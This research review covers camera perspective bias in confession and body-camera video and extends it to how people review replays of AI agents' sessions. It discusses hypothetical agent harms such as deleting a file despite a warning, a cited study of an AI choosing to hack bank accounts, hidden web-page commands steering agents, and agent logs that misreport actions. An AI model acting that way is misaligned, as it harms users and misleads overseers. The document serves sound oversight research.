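Suppose that people watch 100 voluntary and 100 coerced confessions. With suspect-focus, they call 90 of the voluntary ones and 60 of the coerced ones voluntary. With equal-focus, they call 75 and 45 voluntary. They would be right about 130 of the 200 confessions with either camera angle (90 + 40 with suspect-focus, 75 + 55 with equal-focus), so equal-focus would not make them better at telling the two kinds apart. It would protect 15 more coerced suspects, but it would also lead viewers to reject 15 more voluntary confessions. People who would rather free the guilty than convict the innocent might welcome that trade.

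Most of the experiments used only confessions that the researchers believed the police had coerced, so they can't distinguish better judgment from greater leniency. The case for focusing the camera on the interrogator has the same weakness. Lassiter's group showed the film of Page's trial to 42 adults from the Youngstown area of Ohio, who deliberated before giving individual verdicts. The conviction rate was 35 percentage points lower when the confession video showed mainly the detective than when it showed both men equally. The published test appears to treat the 42 verdicts as independent, but people who had discussed the case together may have influenced one another, so the result is less certain than the test suggests.

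Lassiter and colleagues suggest that the view of the detective helped people recognise a false confession, but they acknowledge that nobody has proved Page innocent. Reilly's innocence is better established, because evidence that emerged two years after his conviction showed that he could not have killed his mother. Interrogator-focus again produced the lowest ratings of guilt, and this time they were closer to the truth. But a recording that made every suspect look innocent would also have produced low ratings of guilt for Reilly.

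Lassiter and colleagues ask whether focusing the camera on the interrogator would also help guilty defendants escape conviction. They also question whether it would help when a false confession involves no pressure. For example, a father might walk into a police station and confess to protect his son. Pointing the camera at the detective would show viewers a polite man taking notes, which might make the false confession more convincing.

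## Does body-camera footage make the wearer's acts look less intentional?

In the eight experiments by Turner and colleagues, people who watched body-camera footage judged the wearer's actions less intentional than people who watched the same incident from a camera that showed him. This fits the camera perspective bias in judgments of filmed confessions. Later experiments on police video have had mixed results, though most measured judgments of justification or punishment rather than intent.

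### Shootings, a car window and a bump

In the first experiment, 250 people watched silent footage of three real incidents. Two were shootings, each ten seconds long, and in the third an officer broke a suspect's car window. Each person saw either body-camera or dashboard-camera footage of all three. On the seven-point scale, intent ratings averaged 5.10 for body cameras and 5.61 for dashboard cameras.

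The camera affected judgments of blame and punishment more than judgments of intent. The gap between the groups was 0.43 standard deviations for intent, 0.63 for blame and 0.76 for recommended punishment. If body-camera viewers were more lenient only because they saw less intent, the gap in punishment should normally be smaller than the gap in intent. The camera probably influenced punishment in other ways too, perhaps by changing how dangerous the situation looked.

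In two further experiments, the researchers staged bumps to have more control over what happened, and body-camera viewers again saw less intent. Across all eight experiments, the pooled correlation between camera view and perceived intent was r = 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.38), equivalent to a gap of about 0.63 standard deviations. If you picked one viewer at random from each group, the one with the better view of the actor would give the higher rating about 67% of the time.

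The pooled figure is probably too high for ordinary police video. In the four experiments with real footage, the gap was between 0.33 and 0.47 standard deviations. The pooled figure is higher because it also includes staged clips in which the camera deliberately hid the actor's limbs, and the gap in those clips was close to a full standard deviation.

### Do viewers side with the wearer?

Viewers of body-camera footage may put themselves in the officer's place and adopt his motives. Most police videos shown in court end badly, so these viewers would want to avoid blame and would therefore see less intent. Turner and colleagues tested this explanation against their own, that viewers see less intent when the officer stands out less in the footage.

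In Experiment 4, some of the 348 participants were told to imagine what the officer was thinking and wanted. If body-camera viewers already do this, the instruction should mainly lower the ratings of dashboard-camera viewers, narrowing the gap between the cameras. It did not narrow the gap, which was 0.82 points with the instruction and 0.56 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

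Experiment 5 varied what 260 participants believed about the outcome. Some read that broken glass had injured a baby in the back seat and that the man the officer shot was an innocent father of two. Others read only that the officer was dealing with a suspect. A wish to avoid blame should lower intent ratings for body-camera footage more when the outcome is worse.

The gap was about twice as large for the bad outcome (0.47 points against 0.23), but this difference was not significant either. With about 65 people in each of the four groups, the difference has a margin of error of more than half a point, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The milder version also still showed an officer shooting someone, so viewers who sided with him had something to excuse. The two experiments do not support the motive explanation, but Experiment 5 is too weak to rule it out.

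The bad news about the victims did not raise ratings of intent overall, whichever camera's footage people watched. This is a little surprising, because Malle and Nelson warned that being angry at someone makes their behaviour look more intentional.

### Arms, feet and a photograph

If low visibility causes the effect, showing more of the wearer should remove it. Turner and colleagues tested this with their staged clips of plainly deliberate acts, such as tipping over a cup. Besides the chest-camera view and the view of the whole actor, they filmed from the actor's left shoulder, which showed an arm or a foot.

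Experiment 7 added a version of the chest-camera clips that came with the wearer's name and photograph. The average ratings of intent were as follows:

| View | Experiment 6 (308 people) | Experiment 7 (425 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest camera, limbs hidden | 4.97 | 5.42 |
| Chest camera, with name and photograph | – | 5.48 |
| Shoulder camera, arm or foot visible | 6.46 | 6.58 |
| Whole actor visible | 6.40 | 6.61 |

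A visible arm or foot was enough to remove the difference, whereas the name and photograph had almost no effect. According to one sentence in the paper, the photograph produced higher ratings than the visible limbs. This must be an error, because the published averages are in the opposite order and the researchers call the photograph unsuccessful.

Although the actors had rehearsed their movements, the researchers filmed these views separately, so small differences in performance may have affected the ratings. Those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than a point in both experiments.

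### What the wearer saw and what the wearer did

In The Appeal's *New Study Finds Body Cameras Aren't Objective Witnesses*, Turner said that "we need to see a person to attach judgments of attribution". The failure of the photograph suggests that seeing a person is not enough. A photograph reminds viewers that somebody is wearing the camera, but it doesn't show how the cup fell.

Visible limbs may affect judgments of intent because they are evidence about the act. When a cup tips over and no hand is in view, a viewer can't be sure that the wearer touched it, let alone meant to. A lower rating of intent is then a sensible response to missing information rather than a sign of misdirected attention. Turner and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that a moving arm shows how the act unfolds and gives subtle clues to the actor's state of mind.

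An experimenter could separate the effect of attention from the effect of evidence by recording the wearer once in bright sleeves and once in dull ones. Both recordings would show the same movements, but the bright sleeves would attract more attention. If salience alone affects judgments of intent, viewers should see more intent in the recording with bright sleeves.

Body-camera footage sometimes shows the wearer. Turner and colleagues had people code 393 police videos from YouTube and found that the officer was visible 37% of the time in body-camera videos and 54% of the time in dashboard-camera videos. Across the 26 videos used in their experiments, intent ratings were higher when the actor was on screen for more of the clip. Once the researchers accounted for time on screen, the type of camera made no significant difference to the ratings.

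In their model, ratings are 1.45 points higher when the actor is on screen for the whole video than when the actor is never on screen. For the YouTube videos, a 17-percentage-point difference in screen time would change ratings by only about a quarter of a point. This is a rough estimate from very few videos, and the actor's time on screen can't be separated from how much those videos reveal about the act.

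Footage from a person's viewpoint and footage of that person help with different parts of judging intent. In the corridor collision, a camera on the walker's chest could show that the other person was in plain view for two seconds before contact, which bears on what the walker knew, but it would not show whether he dropped his shoulder. A camera on the wall might show the shoulder movement, but not whether he could clearly see the person ahead.

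Recordings of the killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020 differed in a similar way. According to *Experiment on camera perspective bias in videos of police-citizen encounters* (Pyo, Marteache and Maxfield, 2023), the officers' body cameras showed a man struggling and resisting, while a bystander's video showed several officers subduing one man.

Body-camera footage is also an imperfect record of what the wearer saw and knew. The camera points where the wearer's chest points, even when the wearer is looking elsewhere. In *What do you see?*, Korva, Bennell and colleagues (2022) note that the footage can miss people at the edge of the scene who influenced the officer's decision and leaves out what a dispatcher told the officer beforehand.

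### Low intent, high indictment

In Experiment 8, the one with potential jurors from Illinois, everyone read a police report about an officer who knocked on the window of a car stopped in traffic. The startled driver accelerated and crashed. One group read only the report, while the other two also watched 70 seconds of body-camera or dashboard-camera footage. Their answers were as follows:

| | Report only | Report and body camera | Report and dashboard camera |
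|---|---|---|---|
| Average intent rating (1–7) | 2.10 | 3.09 | 3.63 |
| Would indict for assault | 73% | 49% | 71% |
| Would indict for battery | 76% | 53% | 69% |
| Would indict for aggravated battery | 76% | 49% | 60% |
| Would indict for official misconduct | 79% | 65% | 79% |

People who only read the report saw the least intent, by a full point, yet they indicted about as often as dashboard-camera viewers or more often. That would not be expected if perceived intent determined punishment. Comparing only the two video groups would hide this, because body-camera viewers both saw less intent and indicted less often than dashboard-camera viewers.

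Turner and colleagues suspect that readers imagined something different from what viewers saw. Someone who reads that an officer knocked on a window and a crash followed may picture furious pounding, so a video of an ordinary knock would make the officer seem less deserving of a trial. This doesn't explain why the same video would raise ratings of intent. Viewers may have rated his intent higher because they could see him choose to knock, even though they did not consider the act criminal.

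The results are also clearer for some of the four charges than for others. The groups did not differ significantly on official misconduct, the charge that requires the least evidence. They did differ on aggravated battery, but mostly because people who only read the report indicted at such a high rate. The gap between the two video groups on that charge (49% against 60%) could be due to chance. The published percentages also fit groups totaling 219 people, although the paper reports 203 participants.

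Turner and colleagues used these individual answers to simulate grand juries, much as Caruso, Burns and Converse had simulated trial juries, and found that juries shown body-camera footage were less likely to send the case to trial. Such simulations again magnify differences in individual answers. At the individual rates for assault, a 16-member grand jury that needed nine votes to indict and held no discussion would indict about 36% of the time after body-camera footage and 93% after dashboard-camera footage, although real grand juries rarely indict police officers.

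### Later experiments

Turner pursued the question in his 2020 dissertation. According to NOISE Omaha's *New Bodycam Research* (2020), he again found that people are more likely to judge an officer's actions intentional when the footage shows more of the officer's body. This supports the earlier finding but is not an independent test of it.

The closest outside support comes from *Look there!* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2019). People who watched body-camera footage of an encounter thought the officer's behaviour was more justified, and chose milder punishments, than people who watched surveillance footage of it. But in a comparison of body-camera and bystander footage of four other encounters, body-camera viewers judged the officer more favourably in only one.

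Jones and colleagues conclude that the bias appears mainly when an officer uses his own body to seize someone. They suggest that in these cases the civilian draws more attention than the officer, and that a camera on the officer's uniform can't properly capture the movements that reveal his intent. The second reason fits the idea that viewers are responding to missing evidence.

In *Content and Container*, Boivin, Bernier and colleagues (2022) showed 216 students three staged incidents and found effects in both directions. After watching an officer hit a charging man on the leg with a baton, 48% of body-camera viewers wanted the officer to have more training in the use of force, compared with 27% of surveillance-camera viewers. But body-camera viewers were less critical of officers who shot a man running at them with a knife, with 46% calling the level of force appropriate, compared with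 33% of surveillance-camera viewers.

The harsher judgments of the baton incident may partly reflect chance. Boivin and colleagues made 18 comparisons between cameras for that incident and counted three as significant at a threshold of p < 0.10, when chance alone would produce about two. For the shooting involving a knife, three of six comparisons passed the same threshold, which is harder to attribute to chance.

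An earlier experiment by Boivin's group, with 231 students and 202 police cadets, suggests one way body-camera footage can make the wearer look worse. Cadets who saw a shooting through the body camera had a lower opinion of the officer than cadets who saw surveillance footage, while students' opinions did not differ between the two views. Korva and colleagues report that cadets also thought the suspect was farther away in the body-camera view and more often said that the officer fired too early. A camera can therefore change how urgent a threat looks, regardless of how much of the officer it shows.

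Two experiments found practically no overall effect of the camera. Pyo and colleagues had actors perform a routine traffic stop and showed it to 830 people from the viewpoint of the officer, the driver or a bystander. Ratings of how fairly the officer behaved averaged 5.82, 5.93 and 5.90 out of 7. The groups were large enough to detect a modest difference. However, the officer calmly wrote a ticket for a driver who had missed a stop sign, so there was little doubt about what he meant to do. Pyo and colleagues suggest that the bias may appear only in more contentious encounters.

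Korva and colleagues staged a contentious arrest in which a man pulls away from an officer, falls, hits his head and has a seizure. The 330 students gave similar ratings for how justified the officer was, averaging 5.44 for the body camera, 5.50 for a bystander's camera and 5.58 for a security camera. But with about 80 students in each group, the study could have missed a difference of half a point, which is about the size of the difference Turner and colleagues found for intent in their first experiment.

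Students who trusted the police more judged the officer more favourably when they watched the bystander's video, but trust made little difference among those who watched the body-camera video. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that body-camera footage reduces the influence of prior opinions.

None of this directly contradicts the finding about intent, because a viewer can think that an officer fully meant to pull a man's arm and was justified in doing so. As of October 2026, no independent experiment is known to have repeated Turner and colleagues' comparison using their question about intent.

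There is little evidence on how to correct the bias. Korva and colleagues warned half their students about the camera angle. The warning had no effect, but there was no overall bias for it to reduce. They report that a warning also failed in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, which did find a bias. Granot and Igliozzi (2023), in *Psychological perspectives on the presentation of video evidence*, gave people a more specific instruction, to consider what the scene left out. Their pilot data suggest that this might narrow the gap between body-camera and dashboard-camera viewers.

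Showing people a second view may work better than warning them, because a second camera can show movements that the first one missed. Korva and colleagues report that, in research by Jones and colleagues, people who watched both body-camera and surveillance footage rated the officer much like those who watched only the surveillance footage.

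## How could playback speed mislead someone reviewing an AI agent's session?

When a camera films a man walking towards someone for two seconds, he had two seconds to change course. A pause in an AI agent's session is weaker evidence that the agent had time to reconsider, because it may have been waiting for a server. A reviewer can therefore misjudge an agent's intent even at normal speed, and changing the speed can add to the error. No known experiment has tested this with agent replays.

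### Where the pauses come from

A computer-use agent works in a loop. Its software takes a screenshot and sends it to a model, along with the task and a history of earlier steps. The model returns one or more actions. The software carries them out, waits briefly and takes another screenshot.

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured these delays in *cua-speedrun*. In typical test systems, two to three seconds pass between an action and the next screenshot, mostly because of a fixed two-second wait that gives programs time to respond. For a click in OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, the wait accounted for 2.0 of the 2.5 seconds.

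The model usually takes longer than the desktop operations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, needed an average of 89.5 seconds per task and sent about six batches of actions, or one every 15 seconds. Screenshots, fixed waits and other desktop operations took 12.7 of those seconds. Most of the rest was what Aggarwal and colleagues call agent time, which covers the whole of each request to the model and so includes delays on the provider's server, even when the model is idle.

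Pauses also tend to grow during a session. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two earlier agents on 39 tasks and found that late steps could take three times as long as early ones, mainly because the model had to process a longer history at each step. A reviewer who sees the pauses lengthen before a harmful act might think the agent was hesitating, but the pauses would probably have lengthened anyway.

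### Long pauses and hard thinking

Time on screen measures deliberation only if agents that take equally long do similar amounts of reasoning. The table shows three agents with the same average score on OSWorld tasks in Aggarwal and colleagues' tests. Tokens are the small pieces of text a model generates, including its reasoning.

| Agent and reasoning setting | Average score | Time per task | Tokens per task |
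|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | 1,564 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 s | 2,060 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 91.6% | 136 s | 3,735 |

Claude Opus 5 generated more than twice as many tokens as Gemini 3.8 Flash in 7% more time. Time is no better a measure of computation than tokens, which are also imperfect because some models use more computation per token than others.

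An agent can even take longer when it reasons less. An older Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 492 seconds per task at its low setting and 268 seconds at its medium setting, although it generated over twice as many tokens at medium. At the low setting, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations. Someone who saw only the two durations might think the agent was more careful in the slower runs.

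A short pause can also contain a lot of computation. GTA1, one of the agents that Abhyankar and colleagues timed, uses its model to generate four plans in parallel at every step, then makes another model call to choose one. Parallel calls let an agent consider several options in about the time it takes to consider one.

### Speeding up, skipping and stepping

Replay software commonly lets a reviewer speed up a session, step through it one picture at a time or skip idle time. Each control changes the timing differently.

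Speeding up a recording shortens everything by the same factor. At 8x, a 24-second pause lasts three seconds and a half-second pause lasts about 0.06 seconds. Skipping idle time cuts the parts where nothing on the screen changes, so it mostly removes the time the model spends working and leaves the actions.

In one of GTA1's failures, the agent had to make Bing the default search engine in a browser. Its planning model correctly output an instruction to click the list of search engines, but the model that turns instructions into screen coordinates kept giving a location in the tab bar. The agent repeated this mistake for 18 steps over 27 minutes. At 8x, the session would last about three and a half minutes. Screenshots and actions took up only about 1% of GTA1's time on average, so cutting everything else might leave about 17 seconds of rapid clicking in the wrong place. The agent could then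 look frantic or stubborn, although its plan was sensible and it waited about a minute and a half between clicks.

A reviewer who steps through a session one picture at a time decides how long each picture stays on screen. If she studies a warning for 20 seconds, she may find it hard to imagine that the agent missed it.

A replay made from screenshots can distort time even if nobody changes the playback speed. Suppose the software takes one screenshot per step and shows each for one second. A step that took three seconds then plays at 3x and one that took 30 seconds plays at 30x, so no single speed label would be correct for the whole replay.

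Reviewers who choose their own playback speed may also see different things. In *Development and validation of GLVS (Generic Laparoscopic Video Scoring System)*, surgical reviewers agreed less about full-length videos than about four-minute edited ones. The researchers suggest that reviewers may have fast-forwarded past different parts of the long videos. Average scores for the two kinds did not differ significantly, so skipping may make individual reviews less reliable without consistently raising or lowering scores.

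### A file deleted after a warning

Suppose an agent is clearing old drafts out of a folder. A warning appears that one file has no backup, and three seconds later the agent deletes that file. Here is how the gap might look to a reviewer:

| Playback | Gap on screen | What a viewer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Real speed | 3 s | The agent had time to read the warning and went ahead |
| 0.25x | 12 s | It considered the warning at length and chose to ignore it |
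| 8x | 0.375 s | It acted too quickly to take the warning in |
| Idle time removed | Almost none | It dismissed the warning at once, or never noticed it |

The first inference can be wrong too. Three seconds is enough for a person to read a short warning, but it may not be enough for an agent. If one of the agent's own clicks triggered the warning in the standard OSWorld setup, the next screenshot would arrive about 2.5 seconds later. The model would then have half a second to reply, and a step normally takes many times longer than that.

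The deletion could still happen on time if the model had ordered it before the warning appeared. Agents often send several actions in one batch, such as clicking a field, typing text and pressing Enter. If the warning appears partway through a batch, the remaining actions can run without the model receiving a screenshot of it.

In a faster setup, the model might receive the warning almost immediately and then spend nearly three seconds generating reasoning about whether the missing backup matters. Or its request might wait in a queue for two and a half seconds before the model generates a brief reply. The screen would look the same in all these cases, so a reviewer couldn't tell them apart at any playback speed.

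A clock is therefore less useful on an agent's replay than on slowed film of a person. On film, it shows viewers how long the person really had, even if they still feel that he had plenty of time. On the agent's replay, it would correctly show three seconds, but the reviewer would still not know whether the model had received the warning or how much of that time it had spent computing.

### What the explanations predict for agents

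The main explanation for the slow-motion effect is that viewers feel the actor had more time to plan. If that is right, the deletion should look most deliberate at 0.25x. The effect of 8x is harder to predict, because time-lapse playback hardly changed people's estimates of how long an event had really taken. The slow-motion effect could also be weaker for agents in general, because a viewer who believes that computers think in milliseconds may see three seconds as plenty of time to plan at any playback speed.

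The finding that people see more of a mind in things that move at human speed suggests almost the opposite. Abhyankar and colleagues report that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person under 30 seconds. The recording would have to play at 24x or faster to match a person's pace, so speeding it up might make the agent seem more like someone with intentions, and slowing it down might make it seem less so.

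But the same agent can be slower than a human at some steps and faster at others, which complicates this explanation. Aggarwal and colleagues built a system that enters 100 characters in about 15 milliseconds, but the model may then need many seconds to choose its next action. Speeding up the replay makes the pause look more human and the typing less so. Removing idle time and slowing down the actions would bring both closer to a human pace, but it would make the replay's timing almost entirely artificial.

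Slow motion might make the agent seem less responsible if it weakens the apparent link between cause and effect. At 0.25x, a file that vanished half a second after a click would appear to vanish two seconds after it, and a viewer might wonder whether something else had removed it. Cutting idle time could create a false link by placing the deletion immediately after the warning, as though the agent were reacting to it. Under the planning-time explanation, slow motion would make the agent seem more deliberate, and cutting idle time would make it seem less so.

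Adaptation would matter most to a reviewer who changes speed during a session. After half an hour at 8x, she might slow down to real speed to watch the deletion. If her sense of normal pace has shifted, real speed should look slow, and the agent's three-second pause should seem unusually long. Someone who watched the whole session at real speed would not have this problem.

If slow motion works by changing what people look at, its effect is harder to predict. At 0.25x, the viewer has 12 seconds to read the warning and may assume that the agent took it in as thoroughly as she did. But the extra time could also let her notice that the cursor was already moving towards the delete button when the warning appeared, which would make the deletion look less like a decision to ignore the warning.

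The planning-time explanation has the most support from experiments on people, so the safest guess is that slowing an agent replay will make harmful acts look somewhat more deliberate. The explanations conflict too much to support even a guess about the effect of speeding it up. Yet reviewers have more reason to speed up a replay than to slow it down, because an agent can spend 40 minutes on one task.

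### Surgeons look more skilled at high speed

Some of the best evidence on strongly accelerated video comes from surgery, although it concerns skill rather than intent. *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Surgeon Technical Skill Perception* (Kelly, Petersen and colleagues, 2020) used ten videos of a training exercise, five by experts and five by novices, each shown at nine speeds from 0.4x to 3.6x. 40 online workers without surgical expertise rated each version on a scale from 4 to 20.

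Experts' scores rose by an average of 0.72 points for each 0.4x increase in speed, and novices' scores rose by 0.24. Over the whole range, that amounts to about 5.8 points for experts and 1.9 for novices, though the experts' scores stopped rising at around 2.4x. In a separate test with two of the performances, people could generally tell when the speed had changed. They didn't rate skill in that test, so it doesn't show whether noticing the change reduces its effect.

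In *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill*, Kelly, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with the first minute of 56 real robot-assisted operations. Ratings again rose with speed, but much less. On a scale from 5 to 25, they rose between 0.4x and 3.6x by about 0.6 points for the surgeons with the highest original ratings and 1.1 for those with the lowest.

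Speeding up the video therefore widened the gap in ratings between better and worse performers in the training exercise and narrowed it in real surgery. The researchers suggest that high speed hides the small mistakes of fairly skilled surgeons but not the obvious mistakes of novices. In both studies, faster playback also raised ratings for abilities that have little to do with speed, such as judging depth.

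If faster playback makes an agent look more skilled, it could also make a harmful act look more intentional. People regard skill as part of acting intentionally, as the coin toss story showed, and a deletion looks less like a slip when the agent seems competent. But the surgical raters watched continuous hand movements, which may look smoother when sped up. An agent's cursor often jumps, so faster playback may not make it look much more skilled.

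### What people infer from a fast or slow decision

A delay before an act can suggest planning, but it can also suggest doubt. *How quick decisions illuminate moral character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, published online in 2012) reports two experiments in which people judged someone who made an immoral decision quickly more harshly than someone who made it slowly, and gave extra credit for a quick moral decision. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes one of the cases, in which two people each find a wallet full of cash and keep it. The one who takes longer to decide seems less dishonest because the delay suggests inner conflict.

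This finding and the slow-motion effect can both hold, though they seem to conflict, because Critcher and colleagues measured judgments of character, and a person can struggle with a decision and then act fully on purpose. At 0.25x, the agent's deletion might therefore look both more deliberate and less callous. A reviewer asked only "how bad was this?" could give the same answer at both speeds because the two effects cancel out.

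People can interpret a delay differently depending on whether a human or a machine is responding. Efendić and colleagues asked 486 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, the accuracy of sales predictions that supposedly came from a colleague or an algorithm. Slow human predictions scored 4.85 and fast ones 3.34, while the algorithm's slow predictions scored slightly lower than its fast ones (4.69 against 4.91). People thought slow responses took more effort in both cases, but most considered prediction easy for an algorithm, so the extra effort did not make its predictions seem better.

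A chatbot study found a different result. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use a chatbot for writing or advice. Everyone used the same model, but the server started each answer only after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness 5.76 out of 7, those who waited 9 seconds rated it 6.09, and those who waited 20 seconds rated it 6.11.

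The longer delays were artificial and involved no extra reasoning. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only 14% suspected a technical problem. This is the most direct evidence that people mistake an AI's delay for deliberation, although the participants were waiting for live answers and did not judge intent.

Task difficulty may explain why delays helped the chatbot and hurt the algorithm. In two smaller experiments, Efendić and colleagues told people whether each prediction was easy or difficult. Participants judged slow responses to difficult tasks to be more accurate than fast ones. People may likewise think that good writing or advice takes thought. Other explanations are possible, since Efendić and colleagues' participants only read descriptions such as "after a long pause", and Tan and colleagues found no effect of delay on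 trust.

If difficulty is the reason, reviewers may interpret the same pause before the deletion differently. A reviewer who thinks deleting a draft is trivial may suspect a fault, while one who thinks the missing backup made the choice hard may see deliberation.

All these experiments used human judges, so they don't show whether an AI model reviewing replays would make the same mistakes. It could also make different ones. For example, if its software samples one frame per second from a video playing at 8x, the warning and the deletion will often both fall between two samples. An AI reviewer that reads the time-stamped trace avoids this problem, but it could still mistake a delay caused by a slow server for deliberation.

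## How could the choice of what a replay shows mislead the reviewer?

A replay of an agent's session may show the reviewer only the screen, or also the agent's reasoning text, the user's instructions and the results of tool calls. Like a camera position, each choice draws attention to some things and leaves others out, and the camera experiments suggest how this might affect judgments of intent. The comparison is limited because an agent has no body and its reasoning text can contain information that no camera could record.

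### The views on offer

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, offers most of the common views. Microsoft describes the session replay in its documentation as a series of screenshots that the reviewer can step through. A separate list gives the type, time and screen coordinates of each action. A transcript shows the agent's reasoning messages with a screenshot for each action, and a summary contains the instruction text. A reviewer who only steps through the screenshots can therefore miss what the agent was supposed to do.

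Companies can choose to store the detailed logs without screenshots. The default storage time is seven days, so a reviewer who hears about a harmful act two weeks later may have only the basic transcript.

Other products show words and pictures together. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces 'Computer Use' Automation in Copilot Studio* (2025) mentions side-by-side video previews of how an agent interprets and carries out actions on the screen. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system, shows a text log of plans and actions beside the browser. An interface can also mark the agent's actions on the picture, for example with a highlighted cursor. *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of web agents, recommends that when an agent reports scrolling to the bottom of a page, the interface highlight that spot or show the time of the action so users can check the report.

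Microsoft promotes its replays and logs to teams that need to know "what happened, why it happened, and where". Screenshots and coordinates can show what happened and where, but a reviewer relies mostly on the instructions and the reasoning text to find out why.

### An email to the wrong Sam

Suppose a manager tells an agent to email a salary spreadsheet to her colleague Sam Okafor. The agent attaches the file and writes, "Sam is the right person for this file. Sending it now." It then issues a single batch of actions to click the recipient field, type "Sam O", press Enter and click Send. The mail program's first suggestion for "Sam O" is Sam Osborne, a customer, so the spreadsheet goes to him. The agent receives its next screenshot only after the email has gone.

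Here is how the incident might look in three views:

| View | What the reviewer sees | What the view leaves out | What she may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | Osborne's name appears in the recipient field and the email goes out | The instruction, the reasoning text and the batch | The agent or the mail program slipped |
| Screen beside reasoning text | The same pictures, next to "Sam is the right person for this file" | The instruction and the batch | The agent chose Osborne |
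| Full trace | The instruction naming Okafor, the typed letters, the batch and the time of each screenshot | The computation behind the reasoning text, and why the mail program suggested Osborne first | The agent had no chance to notice the wrong name |

In the second view, the reviewer has more information than in the first but is more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. The agent's sentence was about Okafor, but the reviewer sees Osborne's name on the screen and assumes the sentence was about him.

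The full trace helps here because the agent sent all the actions at once. If it had sent them one at a time, the model would have received a screenshot with Osborne's name before clicking Send. The trace would then show that the name was available to the model, but not whether the model had registered it.

### When the agent is out of sight

A screen-only replay resembles body-camera footage in which the wearer never appears. The reviewer sees a name appear in a field or a file disappear, but doesn't see anyone do it. Turner and colleagues found that viewers saw more intent when an arm or foot was visible. By analogy, reviewers should see more intent in a replay with a highlighted cursor than in one that shows the screen alone.

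A cursor might well be enough to make people think of someone acting. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, notes that people readily attribute intentions to very simple non-human stimuli that behave in the right way.

But a cursor provides less evidence than an arm. An arm can show aim, force and hesitation, whereas an agent's cursor often jumps to its target and doesn't move at all when the agent uses the keyboard. Highlighting the cursor should therefore change reviewers' judgments little if the visible arm mattered as evidence, and more if it mattered because it drew attention. Showing people the same replay with a plain and a highlighted cursor could help decide between these explanations of the body-camera results.

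The effect may be weaker for agents because a reviewer usually knows that the agent was operating the computer. Magentic-UI is an exception because it lets the user take over the browser during a task, so a reviewer watching a screen-only replay can't tell whether the user or the agent sent the email. Labeling each action as the user's or the agent's would help the reviewer more than a brighter cursor.

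Screenshots can also be better evidence than body-camera footage of what the focal actor had in view, because they may be the same images the model received. But *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) explains that web agents often receive a page's code or its accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and other elements on the page. Such an agent may have received text that doesn't appear in the screenshot, or lacked something that only the screenshot showed.

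This matters most when somebody has tampered with the page. Microsoft warns that hidden commands in web pages or screenshots can influence an agent. If a page contained a hidden command to copy every email to Osborne, the screen would show only the agent adding his address.

### Putting the agent's reasoning in the foreground

Showing the agent's reasoning in a large panel may have a similar effect to focusing the camera on a suspect, which made confessions look more voluntary. The panel keeps the agent's words in view, while the user's instruction, a misleading web page or a fault in the mail program may not be visible. If the analogy holds, reviewers will probably give the agent too much credit or blame for what happened.

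An experiment with written stories suggests how much a missing instruction could matter. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 people read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. In another, he only tells it to make money, and the AI chooses hacking. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100:

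| What the user specified | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| Only the goal | 74 | 50 |

A replay that begins when the hacking starts would look the same in both versions, so the reviewer would have to guess what the user had asked for. A wrong guess could shift her view of the AI by more than 25 points. In the third version, the AI chose both the goal and the hacking, but people blamed it no more than when it chose only the hacking.

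Showing more context doesn't always make the AI look less responsible. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story in a further experiment, the user seemed less of a cause, but the AI did not.

These results concern missing information, which is different from camera perspective bias. The confession videos always included the interrogator's words on the soundtrack, whichever way the camera pointed. To test for the same bias in agent replays, an experimenter would have to show everyone the instruction, the reasoning text and the screen, and vary only the size or position of the panels. No such experiment is known.

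People seem to rely on what an agent writes and neglect what the screen shows. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), most participants who tried to work out why an agent had gone wrong relied mainly on its reasoning text, although that text sometimes contained made-up details or too little detail. One participant mistook the accessibility tree for the agent's reasoning and then misdescribed what the agent had done.

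*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used Magentic-UI to order a pizza and two side dishes. The browser showed that the agent had added only two items to the cart, but the log listed three, and the participant believed the log. This is one person's mistake, but it is the kind we would expect from the comparison with suspect-focus filming.

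The comparison partly fails because the suspect-focus effect came from where the camera pointed, while a reasoning panel's effect also depends on what its text contains. If the email agent had written "The manager wants Sam Okafor to have this", the same large panel would have made the email to Osborne look like an accident. Showing an agent's reasoning may therefore make the agent seem more capable of having intentions while making a particular act look less intentional.

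### Clips and full traces

A short clip of the incident saves the reviewer time, but someone has to decide what to leave out. Zhang and colleagues studied 1,177 steps that agents took across 96 web tasks and found that only 25% were needed to check how the agent had reached its answer. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the relevant web pages and restores them with the agent's searches and filters in place. In a test with 14 people, it reduced the time and effort needed to check answers, at least for tasks that people completed correctly.

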